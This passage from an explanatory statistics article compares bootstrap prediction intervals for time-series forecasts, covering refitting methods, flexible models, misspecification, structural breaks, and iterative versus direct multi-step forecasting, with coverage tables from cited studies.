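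An interval that ignores errors in the estimated coefficients still has correct coverage in large samples, because those errors disappear as the data grow. Proofs of large-sample coverage therefore do not distinguish these methods. Pan and Politis set a stricter standard, pertinence, which also requires the bootstrap to reproduce the distribution of the estimation error, scaled up so that it does not vanish, and to keep that error independent of the new outcome's own error.

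Wu and Politis extend the method to multi-step forecasts from nonlinear models. They use leave-one-out residuals for short series because the intervals can still be too narrow after refitting.

### How much the corrections help

Pascual and colleagues compared the backward and forward methods with the normal-theory formula in 1,000 simulations for each design. Each cell of the table gives coverage and average width for three-step-ahead intervals, using a persistent series in which each value depends on the previous two. The mixed errors come from a normal distribution centred on −1 with probability 90% and from one centred on 9 with probability 10%.

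| Errors and stated probability | Observations | Formula | Backward | Forward | Ideal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 80% | 25 | 70.0%, 7.31 | 70.1%, 7.28 | 73.3%, 8.07 | 7.83 |
| Normal, 80% | 100 | 78.0%, 7.74 | 77.6%, 7.70 | 78.3%, 7.80 | 7.83 |
| Mixed, 95% | 25 | 87.5%, 34.3 | 86.0%, 34.0 | 87.8%, 37.8 | 34.1 |
| Mixed, 95% | 100 | 92.7%, 37.1 | 92.6%, 34.9 | 93.0%, 35.5 | 34.1 |

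With 25 observations, the forward method's intervals were wider than ideal on average but still covered too few outcomes. One reason is that their width varied a lot between series, and narrow intervals lose more coverage than wide ones gain. If half the intervals extend 1.5 standard deviations either side of the centre and half extend 2.42, the average is the correct 1.96, but coverage is 92.5% rather than 95%. Intervals centred in the wrong place lose further coverage.

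For the mixed errors, the main advantage of resampling is that it splits the misses more evenly between the two sides of the interval, which overall coverage doesn't show. With 100 observations, 7.2% of outcomes fell above the formula's interval and only 0.1% below. For the forward method, 3.2% fell above and 3.8% below.

Skewed errors can also make the formula's intervals too wide. For a different series with exponential errors and 100 observations, the formula's 80% interval one step ahead covered 88.9% of future values, with a width of 2.53. The forward method covered 78.6%, and its width of 2.19 matched the ideal. The three-step results for this series are less useful because the formula intervals seem to have been miscalculated. Even with normal errors and 100 observations, their reported average width was 27.7, although the correct formula gives 19.7.

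Novo and Sánchez-Sellero retested these methods alongside Pan and Politis's method. They also tested two new methods that refit the model without simulating a history. The new methods give each training case a random weight with a mean and variance of 1, so some cases count more than others. They then refit the model to the weighted data, choosing coefficients that minimise absolute errors instead of squared errors.

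The next table gives results for 95% intervals computed from 25 observations of a series with a coefficient of 0.6. The skewed errors follow a chi-squared distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Each figure is an average over 500 series.

| Method | 1 step, normal | 3 steps, normal | 3 steps, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-theory formula | 91.3%, 3.72 | 89.0%, 4.35 | 90.2%, 13.7 |
| Resampling with fixed coefficients | 90.9%, 3.87 | 88.7%, 4.39 | 88.4%, 13.8 |
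| Backward refitting | 91.9%, 3.95 | 89.7%, 4.51 | 89.9%, 14.4 |
| Forward refitting | 91.9%, 3.98 | 90.1%, 4.57 | 90.8%, 14.5 |
| Pan and Politis, with leave-one-out residuals | 93.8%, 4.29 | 92.0%, 5.03 | 92.5%, 16.3 |
| Random weights | 93.2%, 4.18 | 93.2%, 5.52 | 93.4%, 17.4 |
| Random weights, gaps and leave-one-out residuals | 93.6%, 4.40 | 93.4%, 5.63 | 93.2%, 17.8 |
| Ideal | 95%, 3.92 | 95%, 4.78 | 95%, 14.9 |

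Politis and Wu describe Pan and Politis's intervals as better than the forward method's in both coverage and length. In this retest, the extra coverage came with intervals about 8% to 12% wider. The comparison also changes both the use of gaps and the type of residual, so it cannot show which of them helped.

The coverage gain from random weights can be separated from the gain from minimising absolute errors. When Novo and Sánchez-Sellero kept the forward method but minimised absolute errors, three-step coverage with normal errors rose from 90.1% to 91.8%. Replacing simulated histories with random weights raised it further, to 93.2%, but the average width grew from 4.95 to 5.52.

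With 50 observations and normal errors, the methods' coverage three steps ahead was much closer, ranging from 92.0% to 94.2%. Random weights are also faster. For a series of 500 observations, the basic version took 1.2 seconds, compared with 4.1 for forward refitting and 5.6 for Pan and Politis's method.

The ranking was similar on real data. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero forecast the half-yearly US unemployment rate from 50-observation windows. Two years ahead, the formula and forward refitting each covered 82.4% of outcomes, Pan and Politis's method covered 88.2%, and random weights covered 92.2%. There were only about 100 forecasts, and they overlapped, so gaps of a few percentage points mean little.

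### Flexible models and vanishing residuals

A flexible model can fit its training data so closely that its residuals give almost no information about future errors. Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks*, shows how severe this problem can be by comparing neural networks with kernel models, which forecast from an average of what followed similar past values. The comparison uses artificial series that depend on 1, 5 or 10 past values and have normal errors.

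The table gives one-step results for 95% intervals from 50 observations, averaged over 1,000 series. An ideal interval would be about 3.9 wide.

| Past values used | Model | Quantiles of simulated outcomes | Quantiles of gaps, with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural network | 92.7%, 4.11 | 94.1%, 4.28 |
| 1 | Kernel | 88.6%, 3.53 | 91.5%, 4.07 |
| 5 | Neural network | 90.7%, 4.42 | 92.0%, 4.63 |
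| 5 | Kernel | 54.6%, 2.45 | 69.3%, 4.18 |
| 10 | Neural network | 89.7%, 4.34 | 91.8%, 4.60 |
| 10 | Kernel | 2.1%, 0.08 | 15.0%, 1.16 |

When the kernel model predicts from 10 past values, almost no two stretches of the record are alike, so it nearly reproduces each training outcome. Its residuals are therefore close to zero, and its "95%" interval covers only 2% of outcomes. Refitting cannot fix this, because histories simulated from such small residuals contain almost no noise. Wu draws from ordinary centred residuals, but leave-one-out residuals should help much more here because the model could no longer use the outcome it has to predict.

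More data did not always help the neural network either. For the series that depends on 5 past values, its coverage without refitting fell from 90.7% with 50 observations to 88.0% with 500. At 500 observations, the interval's width corresponded to an error standard deviation of about 0.96, but the forecasts' root mean squared error was 1.22, a difference large enough to explain the low coverage. Refitting and using gaps raised coverage to 91.0%.

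On seven real series from the M4 forecasting competition, the correction helped but often left intervals far too narrow. With 100-observation windows and 10 past values, it raised the network's average coverage over five horizons from 51.0% to 62.4%. With one past value, coverage was 88.9% before the correction and 89.1% after.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For a nonlinear model, each simulated forecast is an average of many simulated paths. Wu's usual settings are 1,000 refitted networks and 5,000 paths from each, or five million paths for one set of intervals.

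### When the model is wrong

Refitting measures how much the chosen model's coefficients might vary, but keeps the model's form fixed. Chatfield considers uncertainty about the form more important than uncertainty about the coefficients. Forecasters often try many models and keep the one that fits best, which makes the fit look better than it is. They then calculate intervals as if they had known from the start that this model was right.

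In one of Chatfield's examples, neural networks fitted to a series of airline passenger numbers had errors whose standard deviation was about twice as large on new data as on the training data. The ratio was even larger for more complicated networks. If the errors are normal and their standard deviation is twice as large as assumed, a 95% interval contains only 67% of new values.

Draper (1995) examined ten econometric models for forecasting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models' forecasts often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. By Draper's estimate, uncertainty about the future within the chosen model accounted for only about 20% of the total variance. An interval based on that part alone is less than half as wide as it should be, and with normal errors a nominal 95% interval would contain the actual value about 62% of the time. Chatfield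 suggests combining several plausible models, weighted by how well the data support them, as one way to include the missing variance.

Novo and Sánchez-Sellero's results on US petrol prices suggest that an error in the model's form, rather than errors in its coefficients, can make intervals too narrow. They fitted each model to 600 weekly prices, so the coefficients of a four-lag autoregression should have been fairly precise. But the 95% intervals from ordinary autoregressions covered only 79% to 89% of outcomes, with or without refitting.

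Quantile autoregression did much better. It lets the coefficients depend on whether the next value will be low or high relative to its forecast. At each simulated step, the forecaster draws a probability at random and uses the coefficients fitted for that quantile. A price can then return towards its usual level after a low draw but behave more like a random walk after a high one. These intervals covered 94% to 98% of outcomes. An older version that leaves out uncertainty about the coefficients did about as well as the new versions that include it, so nearly all of the improvement came from letting the coefficients vary by quantile.

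In artificial data with the same kind of asymmetry, intervals from ordinary autoregressions covered too few outcomes, and their coverage got worse as the series grew from 100 to 1,000 observations. But the flexible model covers fewer outcomes when it is unnecessary. For the simple series with 25 observations in the earlier table, the best quantile method covered 90.4% of outcomes one step ahead, compared with 93.8% for Pan and Politis's method.

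The gap method can allow for a wrong forecasting model if the outcomes come from a different, more general model, because the gaps then include the forecasting model's systematic errors. *Bootstrap Prediction Bands for Functional Time Series* (2020) tests forecasts of whole curves, such as a day's temperatures, using a model that was sometimes wrong. Coverage of 95% intervals for single points on the curve was 92.5% when the model was right and 89.7% when it was wrong in the smallest samples, and 94.3% and 94.0% in the largest. The intervals became wider when the model was wrong, which preserved most of their coverage.

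### Direct models and multiplicative errors

All the autoregression tests above iterate one-step models. The same corrections make sense for direct models, but overlapping errors complicate them. For a twelve-month horizon, the eleven cases on each side of a left-out training case contain some of the same monthly errors, so the forecaster should leave those out as well, or use out-of-sample errors at the same horizon.

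Refitting is harder because a direct model for August does not produce a complete simulated history. The forecaster can simulate one with a separate one-step model, fit the direct model to it, and record the gap between the simulated outcome and the direct forecast. Refitting with random weights requires no simulated history, but cases with overlapping errors must have related weights, because independent weights would treat them as separate evidence and understate the uncertainty.

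For multiplicative errors, a leave-one-out ratio is the outcome divided by a forecast from a model fitted without that outcome. If the forecaster fits a linear model to logs, the regression shortcut of dividing each residual by one minus its leverage applies to the log errors. For example, a ratio of 0.90 has a log error of −0.105. With a leverage of 0.25, dividing by 0.75 gives −0.140, or a ratio of 0.87.

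The gap method also has a multiplicative form, in which the forecaster divides each simulated outcome by its simulated forecast and multiplies the original forecast by the quantiles of these ratios. The bootstrap of Perera and Silvapulle described earlier already applies forward refitting to ratios.

### Breaks that old errors do not contain

None of these corrections helps with a break, such as the competitor's arrival in the earlier sales example, because the leave-one-out residuals and the data used for refitting both come from before the break. Suppose the firm's forecast errors have had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 units, and the competitor reduces sales by 200 units a month. If the forecasts do not adjust, the old 95% interval covers only 48% of outcomes.

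Chatfield warns that no method of calculating intervals is likely to succeed when a sudden change affects many economic series, as the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war did. As a compromise, he recommends using 90% or 80% intervals, which depend less on the extreme tails, and stating clearly that they assume the future will resemble the past. An 80% interval has lower nominal coverage, but it will still fail after a large enough break.

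Once the break is visible, the firm can refit its model and start a new error pool. Under the earlier rule, it needs at least 39 errors to correct each tail of a 95% interval separately. With monthly data, collecting them would take more than three years.

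## Do iterative or direct models give better intervals in practice?

Iterative models usually give slightly more accurate point forecasts than direct models, but few studies have compared their intervals. A model whose point forecasts are accurate on average can still produce intervals that miss the actual value too often.

### Efficiency against robustness

If the one-step model has the right form, iterating makes better use of the data. In the 0.8 series used earlier, an iterative forecaster estimates the one-step coefficient and raises it to the power h. A direct forecaster estimates the h-step coefficient separately. With 100 observations, large-sample formulas give these standard errors:

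| Steps ahead | True coefficient | Standard error, iterative | Standard error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.081 | 0.207 |

At ten steps, the direct coefficient's standard error is about twice the coefficient itself. This has little effect on the forecast because most of the ten-step error comes from events after the forecast origin. Estimating the coefficient adds about 4% to the error variance of the direct forecast and less than 1% to that of the iterative forecast.

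If the model has the wrong form, iterating can compound its errors. Suppose each value is 0.75 times the previous one minus 0.5 times the one before that, plus random noise, but the forecaster uses only the latest value. The best one-step coefficient is 0.5, so the iterative two-step coefficient is 0.25. But the best two-step coefficient is −0.125, because slightly low values tend to follow high ones two steps later. The iterative forecast is therefore on the wrong side of the mean.

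The wrong model also leaves neighbouring one-step errors with a correlation of 0.25, so drawing them independently understates the two-step spread. The table shows the result for 90% intervals, assuming normal errors and a very long record. Distances are in standard deviations of the series.

| Forecast | Source of the spread | Distance either side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Independent one-step draws | 1.59 | 86.7% |
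| Iterative | Recorded two-step errors | 1.74 | 90% |
| Direct | Recorded two-step errors | 1.63 | 90% |

Applying recorded two-step errors to the iterative forecast restores its coverage, as the theorem of Lee and Scholtes implies, but the interval is 7% wider than the direct one. The comparison therefore depends on both how the forecast is made and which errors are applied to it.

### When the two forecasts coincide

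*When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* (McElroy, 2015) gives three reasons direct and iterative forecasts can differ. The forecaster may use different models, fit the same model in different ways, or use different formulas to turn the coefficients into forecasts.

The choice between the iterative and direct formulas matters very little. McElroy proves that they give identical forecasts for a broad class of linear models if the coefficients are the same and the record stretches back indefinitely. The best forecast of August sales in June is the average of the forecasts the firm might make in July, weighted by their probabilities. In a linear model, using the forecast of July sales in place of the actual figure gives exactly this average. With a finite record, the formulas can give slightly different forecasts, but in one of McElroy's examples the differences were minute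 even with three or four observations.

McElroy also forecast six years of US retail sales of women's clothing from data for 1992 to 2001. When both methods used the same coefficients, the direct and iterative forecasts never differed by more than 0.0002 in logs, or about 0.02% of sales. McElroy then refitted the model to minimise errors twelve months ahead instead of one. Its two coefficients changed from 0.389 and 0.445 to 0.073 and 0.912, and the forecasts became steadier but less accurate. McElroy points out that a different test period could easily reverse that result.

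In calculations for models with the wrong form, fitting to a distant horizon generally improved forecasts modestly at that horizon and sometimes made them much worse at others. A forecaster who uses direct models therefore has good reason to fit a separate one for each horizon.

The study did not test coverage. Its plots show 10% intervals because 95% intervals were too wide for the axes. If two methods make the same forecasts from every past origin, they make the same h-step errors, and resampling those errors gives the same interval. The intervals can then differ only if the iterative forecaster simulates one-step errors instead.

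### Point forecasts of 170 economic series

In *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson tested the two approaches on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, covering output, employment, construction, interest rates and prices. The largest earlier study they knew of used nine series.

Forecasts for most series began in 1979. The authors refitted the models every month on the data up to that date and forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They used autoregressions with 4 lags, 12 lags, or a number chosen by one of two standard criteria, AIC or BIC. BIC penalises extra lags more heavily, so it tends to choose fewer.

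The table gives the direct forecasts' mean squared error divided by that of the iterative forecasts, averaged over all the series. Values above 1 mean that the iterative forecasts had the lower error.

| Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

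Direct forecasts did slightly better in models with few lags at short horizons, while iterated forecasts did better in models with many lags and at 24 months. This matches the expected trade-off, since extra lags reduce the model errors that iterating compounds, and direct coefficients become harder to estimate as the horizon grows.

The gains from direct forecasting came mainly from the 35 series on prices, wages and money. With 4 lags, direct forecasts cut these series' mean squared error by an average of 13% at twelve months. With 12 lags, the average gain disappeared. Marcellino and colleagues think these series depend on many past values, so a 4-lag model leaves out too much. For the other 135 series, direct forecasts did not reduce the error on average at any horizon.

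The study compared only point forecasts. Even the largest average difference in the table, 10% in squared error, would make a well-calibrated interval only about 5% wider. Coverage can suffer much more if the forecaster gets the spread wrong, as in the two-step example, and the squared error of point forecasts does not measure that mistake.

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann re-examined the same 170 series in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*. Their theory and simulations favour iterated forecasts in small samples and at long horizons. Direct forecasts may do better if the model misses part of how the series evolves.

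Some recent work on neural networks has the same limitation. Green and colleagues trained iterative and direct networks of equal size on the same data, with 50 random starts, and compared their squared errors two steps ahead. In *To See Far, Look Close*, Ma, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied a compromise in which a network forecasts a block of values, then uses them as inputs for the next block. For example, a network trained to forecast 96 steps reaches step 720 in eight rounds.

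In tests of eight network designs, training on short blocks and iterating generally gave lower squared and absolute errors than training on the full horizon. Ma and colleagues attribute this to distant steps dominating the training, so that the network learns the near ones poorly. Using a separate model for each horizon, instead of one network for every step, would avoid that problem. The tests did not evaluate prediction intervals.

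### Household consumption in Australia

McLean and Dark (2023) measured coverage in *Prediction intervals for model combinations of direct and iterated forecasts*. They developed the method from Victoria's Economic Bulletin that draws matching residuals for iterative and direct models. Their direct models are mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regressions, which forecast a quarterly or monthly figure from more frequent data, such as daily oil prices.

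The MIDAS model needs one draw for the quarterly total, which the forecaster splits equally among the months. The monthly models need a draw for each month of the same past quarter. In each month, the forecaster averages the simulated values from all the models and uses the average as the latest observation in every monthly model. The three averages add up to one simulated total for the quarter.

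Suppose the MIDAS model forecasts a three-month total of 306 and the drawn residual is −9. The simulated total is then 297, or 99 a month. Suppose also that two monthly models forecast 100 and 102 for the first month, and their matching residuals are −4 and −3. Their simulated values are 96 and 99. The average of 99, 96 and 99 is 98, so both monthly models use 98 as the first month's value when they forecast the second month.

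McLean and Dark forecast Australian household consumption one quarter ahead, using 500 simulated values for each 95% interval. They compared two combinations with four conventional models, including two vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several series together. The reported percentages imply the counts in the last column and a total of 75 forecasts, 14 of which fell in the financial crisis or the COVID-19 period.

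| Model | Coverage, full period | Coverage outside the crises | Outcomes covered in the crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, two lags | 85.3% | 96.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Moving average, two lags | 86.7% | 98.4% | 5 of 14 |
| VAR with credit, mortgage rates and sentiment | 86.7% | 98.4% | 5 of 14 |
| VAR with wages, wealth, interest rates and prices | 74.7% | 86.9% | 3 of 14 |
| Three conventional models and ten MIDAS models | 84.0% | 95.1% | 5 of 14 |
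| Three conventional models and two MIDAS models | 81.3% | 91.8% | 5 of 14 |

The intervals from all six methods covered too few outcomes over the full period. The forecasts missed the start of both downturns, so consumption fell below the intervals, and the forecasts then lagged behind the recoveries. For every model, the residuals used to build the intervals did not reflect the errors that occurred at these turning points.

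McLean and Dark report that every method passed their coverage test outside the crises. By their formula, however, a method needs at least 89.5% coverage over 61 forecasts to pass, so both combinations passed but the VAR with 86.9% should have failed.

The combination with two MIDAS models also shows why accuracy and coverage need separate tests. During the crises, its root mean squared error was 3% lower than the best VAR's, a statistically significant difference, but each method's intervals contained only 5 of the 14 outcomes. Over the full period, the combination was again about 3% more accurate, though not significantly, and its intervals contained 61 outcomes, compared with 65 for the VAR.

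The study supports drawing matching residuals in normal times, but it does not compare iterative and direct intervals over several steps. Consumption is a quarterly series and the horizon was one quarter, so the autoregressions forecast only one step ahead. McLean and Dark did not report coverage for MIDAS models alone or any interval widths. The combination might have covered fewer outcomes because its intervals were narrower.

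### The same bootstrap built both ways

Li (2021), in *Semiparametric Block Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Parsimonious Autoregression*, makes a more direct comparison. Li fits a model with only one lag, even when the series depends on more, and resamples blocks of consecutive residuals to preserve the dependence between them that the model misses.

This can work because the same series can be described in more than one way. Suppose each value equals the previous value minus 0.24 times the value before that, plus a new shock. We can also describe each value as 0.6 times the previous value plus an error, where each error is 0.4 times the previous error plus the new shock. The second description has only one lag, but its errors are correlated, so drawing them independently would lose information.

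For the iterative version, Li refits the one-lag model with the backward method described earlier and simulates the future with blocks of four residuals. A five-step path uses one full block and the first residual of another. For the direct version, Li uses the same kind of simulated history but fits a separate one-lag regression for each horizon and adds one randomly drawn residual.

Li tested 90% intervals on 20,000 artificial series of 50 observations. The series followed the model with coefficients of 0.75 and −0.5 from the start of this section, and horizons ranged from one to five steps. With normal errors, coverage five steps ahead was as follows:

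| Method | Fitted model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, blocks of residuals | One lag | 88.3% |
| Iterative, single residuals | Two lags, the correct form | 85.4% |
| Direct, single residuals | One lag | 82.9% |

With so many series, chance accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points. Li plotted the results for the other horizons without giving figures, and the direct intervals did worst overall. The ranking was similar with two kinds of skewed errors and with another stationary series. But when Li used coefficients of 1.2 and −0.2, which make the series wander without returning to a fixed mean, the direct intervals did best. Li recommends forecasting the changes in such a series instead of its level.

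The result favours iterative models for short, stationary series, but the reason is unclear. At five steps, the correct direct coefficient is 0.025 and the iterative coefficient is 0.5⁵, or 0.031, so the two point forecasts should be almost equal apart from estimation error. The gap in coverage may come largely from how the two versions generate and draw the errors.

Li did not report interval widths. A correctly centred normal interval that was 17% too narrow would have 82.9% coverage, but misplaced intervals or widths that vary between series could produce the same coverage. All the errors were residuals, so the test does not show how the two versions would compare with out-of-sample errors.

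### Newer tests of whole distributions

*Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) also favours iterating. Its model, DeepNB-STAR, forecasts weekly counts, such as cases of the parasitic infection amebiasis, at many sites. It simulates each week's counts from a fitted distribution and feeds them into the next week's forecast. In development experiments, a direct version of the same model did worse at every horizon.

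At every horizon on every data set, the finished model also had better probabilistic scores than a combination of three transformers (a type of neural network) that forecast all the weeks directly. The difference was statistically significant one week ahead on three of the data sets, and at all horizons for amebiasis. This second comparison is weaker evidence about iterating, because the models differ in other ways. Neither version resamples past errors, so the ranking might not hold for a bootstrap.

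The same study addresses the concern that iterating accumulates error by showing theoretically that the distance between the predicted and true distributions grows at most in proportion to √h. The bound at four weeks is therefore twice the bound at one week. This result limits the error from estimating the model but does not determine how wide the intervals should be.

Gangwar and colleagues forecast solar and wind power with direct models, which avoid feeding errors back into the model. Their intervals had close to the stated coverage from 1 to 12 hours ahead and scored up to 35% better than those of competing methods on a measure of interval quality. But their method also adjusts the width to current conditions and treats the two tails separately, so the gain is not evidence that direct models beat iterative ones.

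*From Control to Treatment* (2026) compares direct and iterative estimates by both the coverage and length of their intervals, as such a test should. However, these are confidence intervals for a treatment effect, not prediction intervals for future outcomes.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare the three combinations in the earlier two-step table on the same data: an iterative forecast with simulated one-step errors, the same iterative forecast with recorded h-step errors, and a direct forecast with recorded h-step errors. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the error source, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the forecasting model. Comparing only the first and third, as most studies would, mixes the two effects.

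A comparison of iterative and direct models should use the same kind of error for both, either residuals or out-of-sample errors. Otherwise, an iterative model with residuals might look worse than a direct model with out-of-sample errors only because residuals are too small. Both models' forecasts should also have the same origins, horizons and target dates, and the forecaster should choose the number of lags by the same rule. The lag rule can matter a lot, as Marcellino and colleagues' price series show.

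Coverage needs to appear beside width, preferably with separate counts of the outcomes above and below the interval. The interval score combines coverage and width in one number. For an interval from L to U with a permitted miss rate of α, it is

$$S = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d,$$

where d is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the outcome is inside. Lower is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance costs 10. If sales are 1,040, an interval from 920 to 1,030 scores 110 + 10 × 10 = 210, while one from 900 to 1,050 scores 150. If sales are 1,000, the narrower interval wins with 110.

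Intervals with good average coverage can also fail under particular conditions. In a test of one-step forecasts for a wind farm, He and Yang divided the cases into four groups. One method's 90% intervals covered 90.5% of all outcomes but only 76.0% in one group. A version of their own method covered 90.7% overall and between 89.1% and 91.3% in every group, and its intervals were 4% narrower on average. Iterative and direct models with equal overall coverage could also differ under particular conditions, such as after an unusually high value.

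The test also needs many forecasts. With 75 independent forecasts, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a difference like the one Li found could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point requires 900 independent forecasts, and more if the errors overlap.
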